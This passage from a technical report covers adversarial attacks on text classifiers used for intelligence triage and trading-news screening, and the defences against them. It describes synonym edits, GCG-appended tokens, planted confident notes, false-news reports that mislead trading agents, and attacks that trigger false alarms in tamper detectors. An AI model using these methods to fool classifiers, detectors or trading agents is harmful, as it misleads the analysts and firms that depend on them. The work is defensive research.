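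In the third case, the NSA had relevant messages but read them too late. It intercepted two messages on September 10, 2001, and linguists translated them on September 12, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington. Press accounts later quoted one as "Tomorrow is zero hour". The NSA's director at the time, Michael Hayden, told a joint inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees that the messages gave no details of the time, place or nature of an attack. The inquiry criticised translation backlogs and a shortage of linguists, but it did not find that any single report would have revealed the plot.

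Nobody had judged those two messages irrelevant. A classifier that ranks a relevant text too low in a long queue can cause the same delay, and the service would still count the text as found when calculating recall.

### Alerts that nobody has time to read

A more tolerant name search might have helped in each of the first two cases. But tolerating more spellings lowers the threshold for a match, which brings up more innocent people with similar names. KPBS (2010) reported in January 2010 that the National Counterterrorism Center, which maintains the government's central database of suspected terrorists, had only dozens of staff to process thousands of names a day. More matches would have left them less time for each.

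Each extra alarm can make people read the others less carefully, a problem that hospital staff know as alarm fatigue. The expected-cost formula leaves this out because it assigns every false alarm the same cost. In the worked example, analysts open about 22 alerts for every relevant one. If they wrongly dismiss 10 percent of the relevant alerts, they lose almost five texts a day, more than the classifier misses, and the service ends up with about 43 of the 50 relevant texts.

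Suppose a manager now lowers the threshold. Recall rises to 98 percent and the false-alarm rate triples to 3 percent, so analysts face about 3,050 alerts, or 62 for every relevant one. If they rush and dismiss 20 percent of the relevant alerts, the service ends up with only 39 relevant items. A service that measures only its classifier's recall would still record the change as an improvement. The dismissal rates are invented, and the point at which more alerts begin to do harm will vary by team.

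After the Boston bombing, the border agency ordered its officers to review every possible match among departing passengers, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Had the order been in place in January 2012, an officer would have seen Tsarnaev's record. The order also gives officers more matches to review before a flight leaves.

### One model, many users

A second classifier protects against missed texts only if it makes different errors from the first. If two services screen the same 50 relevant texts a day, each with 95 percent recall, and their errors are independent, both will miss a given text with a probability of $0.05^2$, or 0.0025, which averages one text every eight days. If both use the same model with the same threshold, the second catches none of the 2.5 texts that the first misses on an average day.

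Most real pairs would fall somewhere in between. If each classifier misses a share $m$ of the relevant texts and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss a text is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If $m$ is 0.05 and the services' errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 1.3 texts a day are missed by both services, ten times as many as if the errors were independent.

Errors are likely to be somewhat correlated across services, because many developers adapt the same few public models. Using a different model protects against some errors more than others. Jin and colleagues' synonym edits seldom worked on a second model, but Hu and colleagues' flawed arguments often did. The same argument could therefore cause errors in two services that use different models. Funds that share a model may all misclassify the same headline and, by trading on it at the same time, lose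 more than any one fund's tests would predict.

People share errors too. In 2009, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center were both responsible for piecing together terrorism intelligence, an overlap that the White House reviewers describe as intentional, but both failed to connect the reports on Abdulmutallab. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that analysts at both were concentrating on threats to American interests in Yemen, but Abdulmutallab was heading for Detroit.

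### When another source carries the same fact

Missing a text does little harm if the same fact arrives in time from somewhere else. If the fact appears in $k$ texts and the classifier misses each one independently with probability $m$, it misses all of them with probability $m^k$. At 70 percent recall, the service misses 30 percent of facts that appear in one text, but only 2.7 percent of those that appear in three.

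A fund that missed one headline about Norvale Foods' infant formula would probably lose only a few minutes, because dozens of outlets would carry the news, though in a fast market the delay could be expensive. The phone call about the bridging company might be the only evidence that the company was moving, but recall gives the two misses equal weight.

The calculation fails if the texts are copies. If fifty websites reprint a news agency's story, a classifier that misjudges one copy will probably misjudge them all, because the wording is the same. The two warnings about Tsarnaev were similar. Two American agencies received them, but the same Russian service sent both warnings, with substantively the same content, so the second did not independently confirm the first.

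A different search method can help more than another copy. Maiya and colleagues took under 30 minutes to find all seven files their classifier had missed. They searched for telltale terms, filtered by type of report and looked through folders. One of the files was a figure with no text. A text classifier has almost nothing to score in such a file, but a person can still find it through its folder or file type. The search may have been easier because the analysts had already shown that the files were there.

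Sometimes each report contains a different part of the answer, so one can't replace another. Abdulmutallab's father could give his son's name but knew of no plot, while other reports described a plot but only partly identified the man. If a conclusion needs three such reports and the classifier's errors are independent, the chance of finding all three is 86 percent at 95 percent recall and 34 percent at 70 percent recall.

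## Making classifiers more robust

An intelligence service or a fund can clean a text before classifying it, train the classifier on altered texts, combine the classifier's results on many random parts of the text, or run a second program to detect tampering. Each defence stops only some edits. Some newer methods can prove that no edit of a certain kind will change the result, but most of these proofs cover only a few changed words or letters, or replacements from a fixed list.

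### Cleaning the input

Cleaning the text is the easiest defence because the classifier stays the same. Unicode, the standard that gives each character its code, includes a procedure that turns decorative characters, such as letters in circles, into plain ones. It doesn't convert the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a", because they are separate letters, so a cleaning program also needs a table of look-alike characters. The program could apply the table only to words that mix alphabets, which would repair a "Thursday" spelled with a Cyrillic "а" and leave ordinary Russian words unchanged. But this rule would miss "CEO" typed entirely in Cyrillic letters and damage Uzbek texts in which writers mix the alphabets with no intent to deceive.

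Invisible text needs separate treatment. The program can delete zero-width characters, although Persian uses one of them inside ordinary words. It can also discard words that a web page's code hides from human readers, which would have removed "losses and layoffs" in Rizvani and colleagues' experiment.

A simple spelling corrector replaces each unknown word with the dictionary word that needs the fewest changes. It would turn "Feild hospitl" in the invented Varnholt report back into "field hospital" and so raise the score from 0.62 to 0.83. But it may also turn an unfamiliar village name or code name into a common word. "Briging" is one missing letter away from both "bridging" and "bringing", and a corrector that prefers frequent words may well choose "bringing", which would obscure the mention of a bridging company more than the misspelling did.

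Cleaning up odd characters and spelling errors does not help against synonyms such as "mobile clinic", which contain neither. *Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reviews two methods that address synonyms. One gives all the words in a group of synonyms the same code, and the other replaces rare words with more common synonyms. Both need a synonym dictionary, which someone has to keep up to date, and both discard distinctions between words. Treating "convoy" and "column" as one word is probably harmless, but treating "hospital" and "clinic" as one could make it harder to tell a military build-up from a vaccination campaign.

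### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of the text. It looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the damage from the worst permitted edit as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text, $y$ its correct label, $B(x)$ the set of permitted edited versions, $f_\theta$ the classifier and $L$ the loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong. The inner maximum is an attack on the current classifier. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss under that attack, and then the attack starts again.

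A long text has too many possible versions for a training program to check them all and find the worst edit. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed each word in a film review to be replaced by one of a few similar words, which gave the median review $10^{31}$ possible versions. Training programs therefore rely on a search that can miss the worst edit. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) compared adversarial training with an exhaustive check of the permitted versions and found weaknesses that remained after the training.

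Engineers can add some altered texts to the training data without repeatedly attacking the classifier. In Jia and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy under attack from 8 to 35 percent, but most reviews still had a version that misled the classifier.

Pizzimenti and colleagues retrained their classifier for declassified NATO documents to resist the edits that had misled it. Its accuracy on the validation documents fell from 87.2 percent to between 72.3 and 74.2 percent, so its error rate roughly doubled, to between 26 and 28 percent. The false-negative rates were lower, at 6.4 to 17.0 percent, so they must cover only one kind of error or a different set of documents. They also can't measure missed threats, because the classifier predicts how secret a document is.

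Whether the retraining is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If the fall in accuracy applies to ordinary documents and an opponent alters one document in 1,000, the service would accept about 140 extra errors to protect the one altered document.

Classifiers built on large language models have lost much less accuracy, at least against a narrower attack. He and colleagues trained classifiers on film reviews using several methods, then attacked each one by appending tokens chosen with GCG, the gradient-based search that Howe and colleagues also used. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters.

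| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | GCG attack success rate | Trillions of operations per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98% | 97% | – |
| Collection of attacked texts | 100% | 58% | 3,750 |
| Latent adversarial training | 95% | 2% | 167 |
| He and colleagues' cheaper version | 98% | 15% | 140 |

Latent adversarial training perturbs the numbers inside the model's layers instead of searching for actual tokens. These numbers can change gradually, so the program can follow the gradient. The attack still takes up about two-thirds of the computation. To save some of this computation, He and colleagues prepared attacks on a slimmed-down copy of the model. They also froze the model and trained only a small add-on with 0.0066 percent as many parameters. These shortcuts cut peak memory use by 57 to 74 percent across the three models they tested, which may matter more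 than the saving in computation to a service that has to train on its own secure machines.

The smaller copy has to stay close to the full model. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, removing a quarter of the neurons in certain layers of the copy raised the success rate of GCG attacks from 26 to 33 percent. Removing half raised it to 89 percent, because attacks prepared on the copy no longer resembled attacks on the full model.

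The lower-compute version also did badly on Qwen-2.5-3B when attacked with random tokens. These misled the classifier 38 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent after full latent training, and worked better than GCG. He and colleagues suggest that the random tokens exploited a tendency to label negative reviews positive, which GCG hadn't fully exposed. A defence that resists a stronger search method such as GCG may therefore still fail against a simpler attack.

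Two differences probably explain why these classifiers kept their accuracy when the NATO classifier did not. The film reviews have only two labels, while the NATO documents have five. More importantly, appended tokens leave the review intact, so a classifier can learn to ignore them without losing any evidence. The NATO edits overwrote up to 40 percent of the words, including those that indicated the right label.

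### Voting over random parts of a text

Most attack programs change as few words as possible to preserve the meaning, so most of an altered text is still original. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022) introduces a defence based on this, called Sample Shielding. It draws 100 random samples from a text, each containing 30 percent of the words, classifies every sample and takes a majority vote. It needs no retraining, so a firm can use it with a classifier that belongs to someone else.

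Rusert and Srinivasan attacked three classifiers with four programs, including TextFooler and TextBugger. They defined the attack success rate as the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. Against most of the unprotected classifiers, the rate was above 80 percent. Classifying random samples of each text's words and taking a vote reduced it to between 13 and 36 percent. For example, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on news items from 99.6 to 18.7 percent, and voting raised it to 75.5 percent. On unaltered news items, voting lowered BERT's accuracy to 94.5 percent.

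Sampling whole sentences instead of words works better for BERT on long texts, because the samples are still grammatical. It raised BERT's accuracy on altered film reviews from 1 to 78.1 percent without lowering accuracy on unaltered ones. But news items average only 43 words, which leaves few sentences to sample, and BERT's accuracy on altered news items recovered to only 29.6 percent.

Voting over random samples of a text's words reduces the influence of a few altered words, but also that of a few genuine ones. A film review expresses the same opinion in many places, so a third of its words are usually enough to classify it, but an intelligence report may contain the decisive fact only once. If each sample keeps 30 percent of the words, both words of "field hospital" survive in about 9 percent of samples. A classifier that needs the phrase would reject the other 91 percent, so the report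 would lose the vote even if nobody had altered it. The service could instead pass on any text that the classifier flags in at least 5 percent of samples, but it would get more false alarms.

The extra computation may also be a problem. A service that collects 100,000 texts a day would have to run its classifier ten million times. That is manageable with a small model but takes a lot of computing power with a large one.

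### Detecting altered texts

A detector flags texts that show signs of tampering so that a person can check them. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, built one on the idea that altered texts are unstable. Their program uses the gradient to find the 20 words that most influence the classifier, masks each in turn, and records how far the embedding of the whole text moves. The embedding moved about twice as far in altered texts as in normal ones, and they trained a small neural network to recognise the pattern.

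Across 18 combinations of dataset, attack and model, the detector classified 75.5 to 96.8 percent of texts correctly, exceeding 85 percent in 13 combinations. Tuck and Verma found that attacks a detector had not been trained on could be harder to detect. They used the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are justified and has a maximum of 1. A detector trained on misspellings scored 0.94 on other misspellings but 0.65 on word substitutions proposed by BERT. Training on word substitutions worked better because those detectors also recognised misspellings well.

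Half of the texts in these tests were altered, which is far more than a service would expect to receive. If ten texts in 100,000 are altered and a detector correctly classifies 90 percent of both altered and unaltered texts, it will catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 10,000 unaltered texts.

An attacker can also cause false alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a program that inserts words next to the most influential ones in a text. It searches for insertions that set off the detector while the classifier still gives the right label. On average, this lowered the accuracy of two detectors by 39 percentage points and that of a third by 62. In one test on short reviews of films, the classifier labelled 99 percent of the texts correctly, but the detector flagged 96 percent of them as tampered with.

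Staff who keep checking these alarms and finding that the labels are correct will lose time and may stop trusting the detector, even though the alarms are arguably correct because somebody had altered the texts. Rusert gave three people the text and both programs' outputs and asked them to judge whether an attack was under way. Their majority verdict matched the detector's for 87 percent of unaltered texts, 67 percent of texts from an ordinary attack, and 41 percent of texts designed to cause false alarms.

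Rusert proposes ignoring an alarm when the classifier's confidence is above about 0.9. On news items, this raised one detector's accuracy on the false-alarm texts from 34.9 to 82.6 percent, but lowered its detection of ordinary attacks from 96.8 to 88.9 percent. It also lets an attacker get past the detector by making the classifier confidently wrong. Yao and colleagues made a classifier confidently wrong by planting notes worded with certainty. Retraining a detector on the false-alarm texts helped less. After a new attack, three retrained detectors were right about only 12 to 16 percent of film reviews, up from 3 to 11 percent.

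The program needs scores from both the classifier and the detector. People outside an intelligence service don't have those scores, but an employee who can test messages against a commercial compliance product might get them.

### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers often test a defence on texts altered to fool an unprotected classifier. The 2025 study *Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* used 4,000 such reviews. Replacing random words with others from a topic's vocabulary restored the correct label for 83.7 percent of them, and a combination of three defences restored it for 93.2 percent.

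Such results overstate how well the defence works, because most attack programs stop as soon as the label changes. The greedy search on the report about the bridging company stopped at a score of 0.69, just below the threshold of 0.70. Almost any random disturbance might push that text back over the threshold. An attacker who knew about the defence would keep editing until the score fell to 0.50 and would probably test the result against a copy of the defence.

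Rusert and Srinivasan also tested an informed attacker, who ran Sample Shielding during the search. These attacks succeeded less often than before, at most 10 percent of the time with one exception, partly because the random votes gave the search unreliable feedback. But an informed attacker can instead prepare the edits on the unprotected classifier, as an uninformed attacker would, and expect the same success rate of 13 to 36 percent. That is the range to plan for. An attack designed to beat Sample Shielding might succeed even more often, for instance by averaging many votes before choosing each edit.

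A defence can make feedback less useful to an attacker without making the classifier more robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that defences that merely obscure the gradient give a false sense of security. The attacker may find another way to estimate the gradient, or use an attack that doesn't need it.

Even a careful test with informed attackers can only show that those particular attacks failed. Someone may find a better one the following month.

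### Interval bounds for word substitutions

Certified robustness removes the need to guess what the next attack will be. A certificate for a text $x$ is a proof that the classifier $f$ gives every permitted version the same label:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \in B(x)$$

Jia and colleagues obtained such proofs with **interval bound propagation**. For each word, the program finds the lowest and highest values of each number in the embedding across all permitted substitutes. It then uses these limits to bound the result of every calculation in the network, layer by layer, up to the final score.

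For example, in a simplified classifier, each embedding has two numbers, and the raw score is a weighted sum with weights of 2 and 1. "Convoy" has the embedding (0.5, 0.2) and adds 1.2 to the raw score. Its only permitted substitute, "column", has (0.3, 0.4) and adds 1.0. The program records only that the first number lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest combination, (0.3, 0.2), would add 0.8, although neither word has that embedding.

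The report needs a raw score of about 0.85 to pass. If the rest of the report adds 0.1, the total can't fall below 0.9, and the program certifies that the report will pass with either word. If the rest adds nothing, the lower bound is 0.8, so the program can't certify the report, even though its real score with "column" would be 1.0. A missing certificate therefore doesn't prove that a successful attack exists.

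In this simple classifier, the bounds for different words add together, so one calculation covers every combination of substitutes. The method can therefore handle $10^{31}$ versions of a film review without listing them.

The bounds have to be tight to be useful, so Jia and colleagues trained their networks to tighten them. Training minimised a mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst loss:

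$$(1-\kappa)\,L + \kappa\,L_{\text{upper}}$$

The weight $\kappa$ rose gradually from 0 during training, and the set of permitted edits grew with it. The resulting networks classified 75 percent of film reviews correctly under attack, compared with 8 percent after ordinary training. The attacker could replace every word in a review, but only with one of at most eight substitutes from a list that the researchers knew in advance.

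Those networks were small. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the interval between the lower and upper bounds grows exponentially with depth, and that in a network as deep as BERT it becomes too loose to certify anything.

Misspellings are another obstacle. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes interval methods as unsuitable for models that split words into pieces. A misspelt word may break into several tokens, so there is no single embedding to put an interval around. The 2019 study of symbol substitutions did certify robustness to single-letter replacements. These keep the number of characters the same, so they suit a classifier that processes text letter by letter.

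### Random masking

Another way to obtain a certificate uses only the classifier's predictions on random versions of the text, so it works with networks of any depth. SAFER, an early method of this kind, replaced words with random synonyms. According to the 2022 study of causal intervention, SAFER gained some robustness, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96 to 82 percent.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, introduced RanMASK, which masks words instead of replacing them. It classifies many copies of a text, each with a different random set of words masked, and takes a vote. The method needs no list of synonyms because its robustness proof does not depend on what an attacker changes a word into. A misspelling and an unrelated replacement each count as one changed word.

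Take a report of 30 words, of which each copy keeps three. There are $\binom{30}{3} = 4060$ ways to choose the three words. Suppose an attacker has changed two of the 30. A sample avoids both if all three of its words come from the other 28, which can happen in $\binom{28}{3} = 3276$ ways. The probability is

$$\frac{3276}{4060} \approx 0.81$$

These samples are identical for the original and the altered report, so the classifier gives them the same labels. Only the labels of the other 19 percent can differ, so however the attacker changes the two words, the vote share for any label can shift by at most 0.19.

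If there are two possible labels and "relevant" receives 75 percent of the votes on the original report, it will still have at least 56 percent after an attack that changes two words. Any original share above about 69 percent is safe against such an attack. Changing three words could shift the share by up to 28 percentage points, reducing 75 percent to 47 percent, so the certificate for this report covers at most two changed words.

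In general, if a text has $n$ words, each sample keeps $k$ of them and an attacker changes $d$, the largest possible shift is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Keeping more words per sample gives the classifier more evidence but makes each sample more likely to include a changed word. With six words instead of three, two changes could shift the vote by up to 37 percentage points, so "relevant" would need 87 percent of the votes.

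A program could classify all 4,060 samples of a 30-word report, but longer texts have far too many, so it classifies a random selection and allows for sampling error. If 750 out of 1,000 samples are classified as "relevant", the true share is at least about 0.73 with 95 percent confidence, and this is still above 0.69. The certificate therefore holds only at a stated confidence level.

Using RanMASK, which hides a share of the words in a text, Zeng and colleagues certified over half of a set of news items against changes to any five words, and over half of a set of short film reviews against changes to any two. *MaskPure* (2024), which describes a related defence, shows how the result for news items depends on the share of words hidden.

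| Words masked | Accuracy | Changed words that over half of the texts withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 |

When 90 percent of the words are masked, a news item of average length has only about four words left in each sample. That is apparently enough to tell sport from business when the label is decided by a vote over thousands of samples, but it would rarely be enough to tell whether a bridging company is moving or has cancelled its move.

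The published certificates also rely on an approximation. The shift can be smaller than $\Delta$ because some of the samples that contain a changed word voted for another label before the attack. If a share $\beta$ of the samples with a changed word originally voted for the winning label, the shift is at most $\beta\Delta$. Calculating $\beta$ for every possible choice of changed words would take too long, so both studies estimate it with the winning label's overall vote share. That estimate may be too low, because an attacker will change the most informative words, and samples that contain those words probably vote for the right label more often than others. The simple bound of 0.19 doesn't depend on this estimate.

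*RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to systems that rank texts, as a triage system does when it orders the analysts' queue.

### Certificates for inserted words and changed letters

Certificates from random masking hold only if the altered text has the same number of words as the original, so they don't cover an attacker who adds or removes a word. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) covers insertions, deletions and replacements by deleting random tokens instead of masking them. If someone inserts "reportedly" into a report, any sample that deletes that word is identical to a sample of the original. With masking, a placeholder would take the word's place, and the sample would still be one word longer than any sample of the original.

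Huang and colleagues' method deletes a larger share of a long text than of a short one, because long texts contain more repetition. On four collections, including spam and unreliable news, its accuracy was within two points of that of earlier methods, and the average number of certified edits rose by over 50 percent. They also report that the number of altered versions covered by the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to only four or five more edits in a text of 300 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. A single token in such a text can be replaced in 15 million ways, so each additional edit adds about seven orders of magnitude.

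The method runs the classifier 1,000 times to label a text and another 4,000 times to certify it. Labeling and certifying 100,000 texts a day would therefore take 500 million runs a day.

LipsLev, the method Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher present in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), needs only one run of the classifier per text. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one into the other. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that LipsLev divides each layer's output by the most it could change per edit, so one edit can change the final output by at most one unit. If one edit can reduce the winning label's lead by at most 1 and the lead is 2.5, two edits cannot overturn the result.

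LipsLev is fast, but its coverage is low. In a test on news items sorted into four topics, it gave 38.8 percent of items a correct label and a proof that no single-character edit could change that label. For two edits, the figure was 13.9 percent. Even a two-edit proof wouldn't cover "feild hospitl", which is three edits away from "field hospital" because swapping two letters counts as two replacements. The method also works only for convolutional networks, an older design, and Huang and colleagues note that its accuracy and guarantees are well below those of random deletion.

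Researchers are also trying to certify large language models, using the same kind of vote as for other classifiers. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words in a prompt and fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, so the model receives plausible sentences instead of fragments. The vote then tolerates a small number of changed words. Each vote needs a separate run of the model, so certifying a large model takes much more computation than certifying BERT.

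Replacing words with wholly random ones does much more harm than masking them, because a random word can point to the wrong answer. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) measured this for a classifier of prompts that combine text and an image. Accuracy on its test prompts fell from 100 to 75.7 percent when random tokens replaced 10 percent of the text, to 32.4 percent when they replaced a quarter, and to 3.8 percent when they replaced half.

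When the study randomised only tokens appended to the end of the prompt, accuracy was still 88.8 percent at the highest randomisation rate. But the resulting certificate covers only attacks that add words at the end, and an attacker could put them at the beginning instead.

### What a certificate leaves out

Robustness certificates are defined by edits because computers can't reliably measure changes in meaning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning. Inserting "not" is a single edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change 20 words out of 30. Random masking certified a typical news item against only five changed words, too few to cover such a paraphrase. Interval bounds can cover a replacement for every word, but not a reordered sentence or a word missing from the permitted list.

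The second error is a problem for intelligence work because a guarantee against any one-word change, like the one La Malfa and colleagues proved for some film reviews, covers opposites as well as synonyms. This is the right behaviour for a classifier that only sorts reports by topic, but a classifier that estimates the threat of an attack may be guaranteed to ignore the most important word in the report. Interval bounds avoid some of this problem because engineers choose the permitted substitutes and can leave out opposites, but the engineers then have to trust their synonym list.

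A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. A classifier that rejected every text would be certifiably robust against all edits but have a recall of zero. The published figures therefore count only texts that the classifier also labelled correctly. Texts close to the decision threshold are the least likely to get a certificate, and in a triage system these may include the ambiguous reports that an analyst most needs to see.

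Flawed arguments and planted notes usually add many more words than the certificates allow. Changes made before the text reaches the classifier can also fall outside the proof. If an attacker alters a few pixels in a scanned page, the character recognition program may misread any number of words, and a guarantee that covers two changed words won't help. A certificate also doesn't protect against a fabricated report, because the proof only covers changes in wording and doesn't test whether the report is true.

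## Testing and supervising a triage system in use

An organisation that can't make its classifier fully robust can still measure how often the classifier fails and limit the harm. It needs to test the classifier before deployment, regularly read rejected texts afterwards, and set rules for what people and machines may do with the results.

### Testing before deployment

The test texts should come from the material the system will sort. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains detailed public rules for assembling them. Developers train the model on one set of data, tune it on a second and share a third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves, which shares no items with the others, allows for erroneous inputs and includes kinds of data new to the model. Developers who can see the test texts may adjust the classifier to suit them, even without meaning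 to, and the test result then overstates how well it will do on new texts.

A large language model may also have learned during training how a past event turned out. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, fell by 51 to 62 percent when the test period moved past the end of the model's training data. A fund should therefore test on news published after the model's training data ends.

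Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, because any classifier can find more relevant texts by flagging more texts overall. If analysts can open about 1,000 alerts from 100,000 texts a day, testers should set the threshold so that the classifier flags 1 percent of irrelevant texts, then measure recall. Wang and Saxena want researchers to test defences for trading agents in the same way, because the named sources and urgent tone that make a false report effective are also common in real news.

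Testers should keep the same threshold for altered texts, since in daily use nobody knows which texts are altered. To test accidental errors, they can run recorded calls through the service's own transcription and translation software, which makes more realistic mistakes than a program that scatters typing errors. To test deliberate edits, they can use a search program with full access to the classifier to look for edits that cause misclassification, and have analysts discard any that change the text's meaning.

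Free software libraries can generate the edits, as *Adversarial natural language processing* (Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, 2025) notes, but someone has to check that they preserve the meaning. One example in the article replaces "excellent" with "terrible" in a review and treats the meaning as unchanged. The swap reverses the meaning, so a classifier would be right to change its label. Such reversals belong in a separate test, which the classifier fails if its label stays the same.

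An average can hide a serious weakness in one language or source. Suppose a test contains 200 relevant texts, 180 in English and 20 in Persian. If the classifier finds 171 of the English texts and 9 of the Persian, overall recall is 90 percent, but it is 95 percent in English and 45 percent in Persian. Small samples also make recall estimates imprecise. Even if the classifier had found 18 of the 20 Persian texts, its true recall in Persian could plausibly be between 68 and 99 percent. Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions* warns that weak performance outside English could lead agencies to suspect the wrong people and overlook real threats.

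The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because models are sensitive to small changes in input. The systems also change quickly, and a vendor may update a hosted model after it has passed the test. An organisation should repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or the transcription software changes.

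### Auditing the rejected texts

After deployment, the main problem is that misses are so rare among the rejected texts. In the earlier example of a classifier whose recall had fallen to 70 percent, 15 relevant texts a day lay among about 99,000 rejected ones. If a reviewer reads a random 1,000 of them each day, the expected number of misses found is

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{15}{99{,}000} \approx 0.15$$

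or about one every seven days. At 30 seconds a text, this takes more than eight hours a day, so a full-time reviewer would find one missed text a week. At 95 percent recall, with 2.5 misses a day, it would be one every 40 days.

Finding nothing is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose the reviewer reads 3,000 rejected texts and none is relevant. If a share $p$ of all rejected texts is relevant, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

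$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

But 0.1 percent of 99,000 texts a day is 99 misses. Analysts in the example confirm 35 relevant texts a day among the alerts, so the audit result is consistent with recall as low as 35 out of 134, or 26 percent. With the actual 15 misses a day, a sample of 3,000 has a 63 percent chance of containing none. To lower the upper bound to 15 a day, the reviewer would have to read about 20,000 texts without finding a miss, which would take a month.

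These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every relevant text. If the reviewer recognises only 80 percent of them, the upper bound after 3,000 texts rises from 99 to about 124 misses a day.

### Finding misses with less reading

Reviewers can find more misses by reading extra texts that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 2,000 of the 99,000 rejected texts fall in that range and contain nine of the 15 misses. A reviewer who reads 500 of these and 500 of the other rejected texts each day will find about 2.3 misses a day, or 16 a week instead of one.

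The raw count no longer represents the whole pile, so each group needs its own weight. If a group contains $N_h$ texts and the reviewer reads $n_h$ of them and finds $m_h$ misses, the estimated total is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\, m_h$$

A miss found near the threshold counts as four misses, and one found elsewhere counts as 194, so the estimate will vary widely from day to day. The reviewer still can't skip the low-scoring texts, because some attacks, such as Yao and colleagues' planted notes, make a model misclassify texts with high confidence.

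An auditor can measure recall quickly by planting texts known to be relevant in the intake and counting how many the system flags. If it flags 70 out of 100, its recall on such texts is probably between 60 and 79 percent, so 100 texts are enough to distinguish it from a system with 95 percent recall. The auditor could collect that evidence in a week.

The result applies only to texts like the planted ones. If the auditor writes them all in tidy English, the test won't cover misspelt unit names. A planted phone call should enter as audio, so that it also tests the transcription and translation software. The auditor needs a separate list of the planted texts, because a label inside a text could affect its score. Someone also has to use the list to remove the planted texts before they reach a commander or the next training set. A fund should plant false headlines only in a copy of its system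 that can't place orders.

Another method is to run a second model on the rejected texts and read whatever it flags. The Department of Defense manual calls a comparison of similar systems differential testing and treats disagreement as a sign of a possible fault. Suppose the second model also has 70 percent recall and flags 1 percent of irrelevant texts. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it will flag about ten of the 15 misses, along with roughly 990 irrelevant texts. Reading these takes as much work as reading the random sample but finds about ten misses a day instead of one a week. If the two models' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second model will flag about five of the 15.

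The less the two systems have in common, the better. A keyword search, like the one that found the files Maiya and colleagues' classifier had missed, does not rely on a trained classifier. Random sampling is still needed for texts that every method rejects.

### Checking the source before acting

Auditing rejected texts doesn't help with false reports that the classifier has interpreted correctly. Wang and Saxena assumed an attacker with only a public account on a platform such as X. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading schemes, they found none that both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets' reports.

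A firm can check whether an item arrived through the outlet's own authenticated feed, which would stop most posts from strangers. This check would not have stopped the false Associated Press report of 2013, because it came from the agency's real account. Requiring confirmation from a second outlet with its own reporters would have. Reprints of the first outlet's story should not count as confirmation.

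A fund that always waits for confirmation will often trade after its competitors. It can compromise by allowing only small trades on unconfirmed reports. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, a false report led the agent to commit about \$16,000, roughly 80 percent of its buying power. A \$2,000 limit would have cut that amount to an eighth.

The limit has to apply to the combined orders that result from one report. In Ren and colleagues' fictional NVIDIA example, the agent bought shares on two different days because of one altered headline, so a limit on each order could have let both through. The firm has to record which stored belief led to each order so that it can add the related orders together. These records should come from outside the agent where possible. In the same example, the broker's statement shows 2,800 shares, while the agent's stored belief is 3,000. Ren and colleagues found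 no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

An intelligence service may have no second text to wait for. If the phone call about the bridging company is the only sign of a river crossing, waiting for another source to confirm it could be worse than acting on a false report. The service can pass the report on at once, marked as unconfirmed, and ask for satellite images of the river. It should still wait for confirmation before taking actions that are hard to undo, such as a strike.

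### What human reviewers catch

People usually understand altered text correctly but often fail to notice the changes. Li and colleagues' readers noticed fewer than a third of the planted errors, and Rusert's volunteers could not reliably tell whether an attack was under way, even when shown a tampering detector's output.

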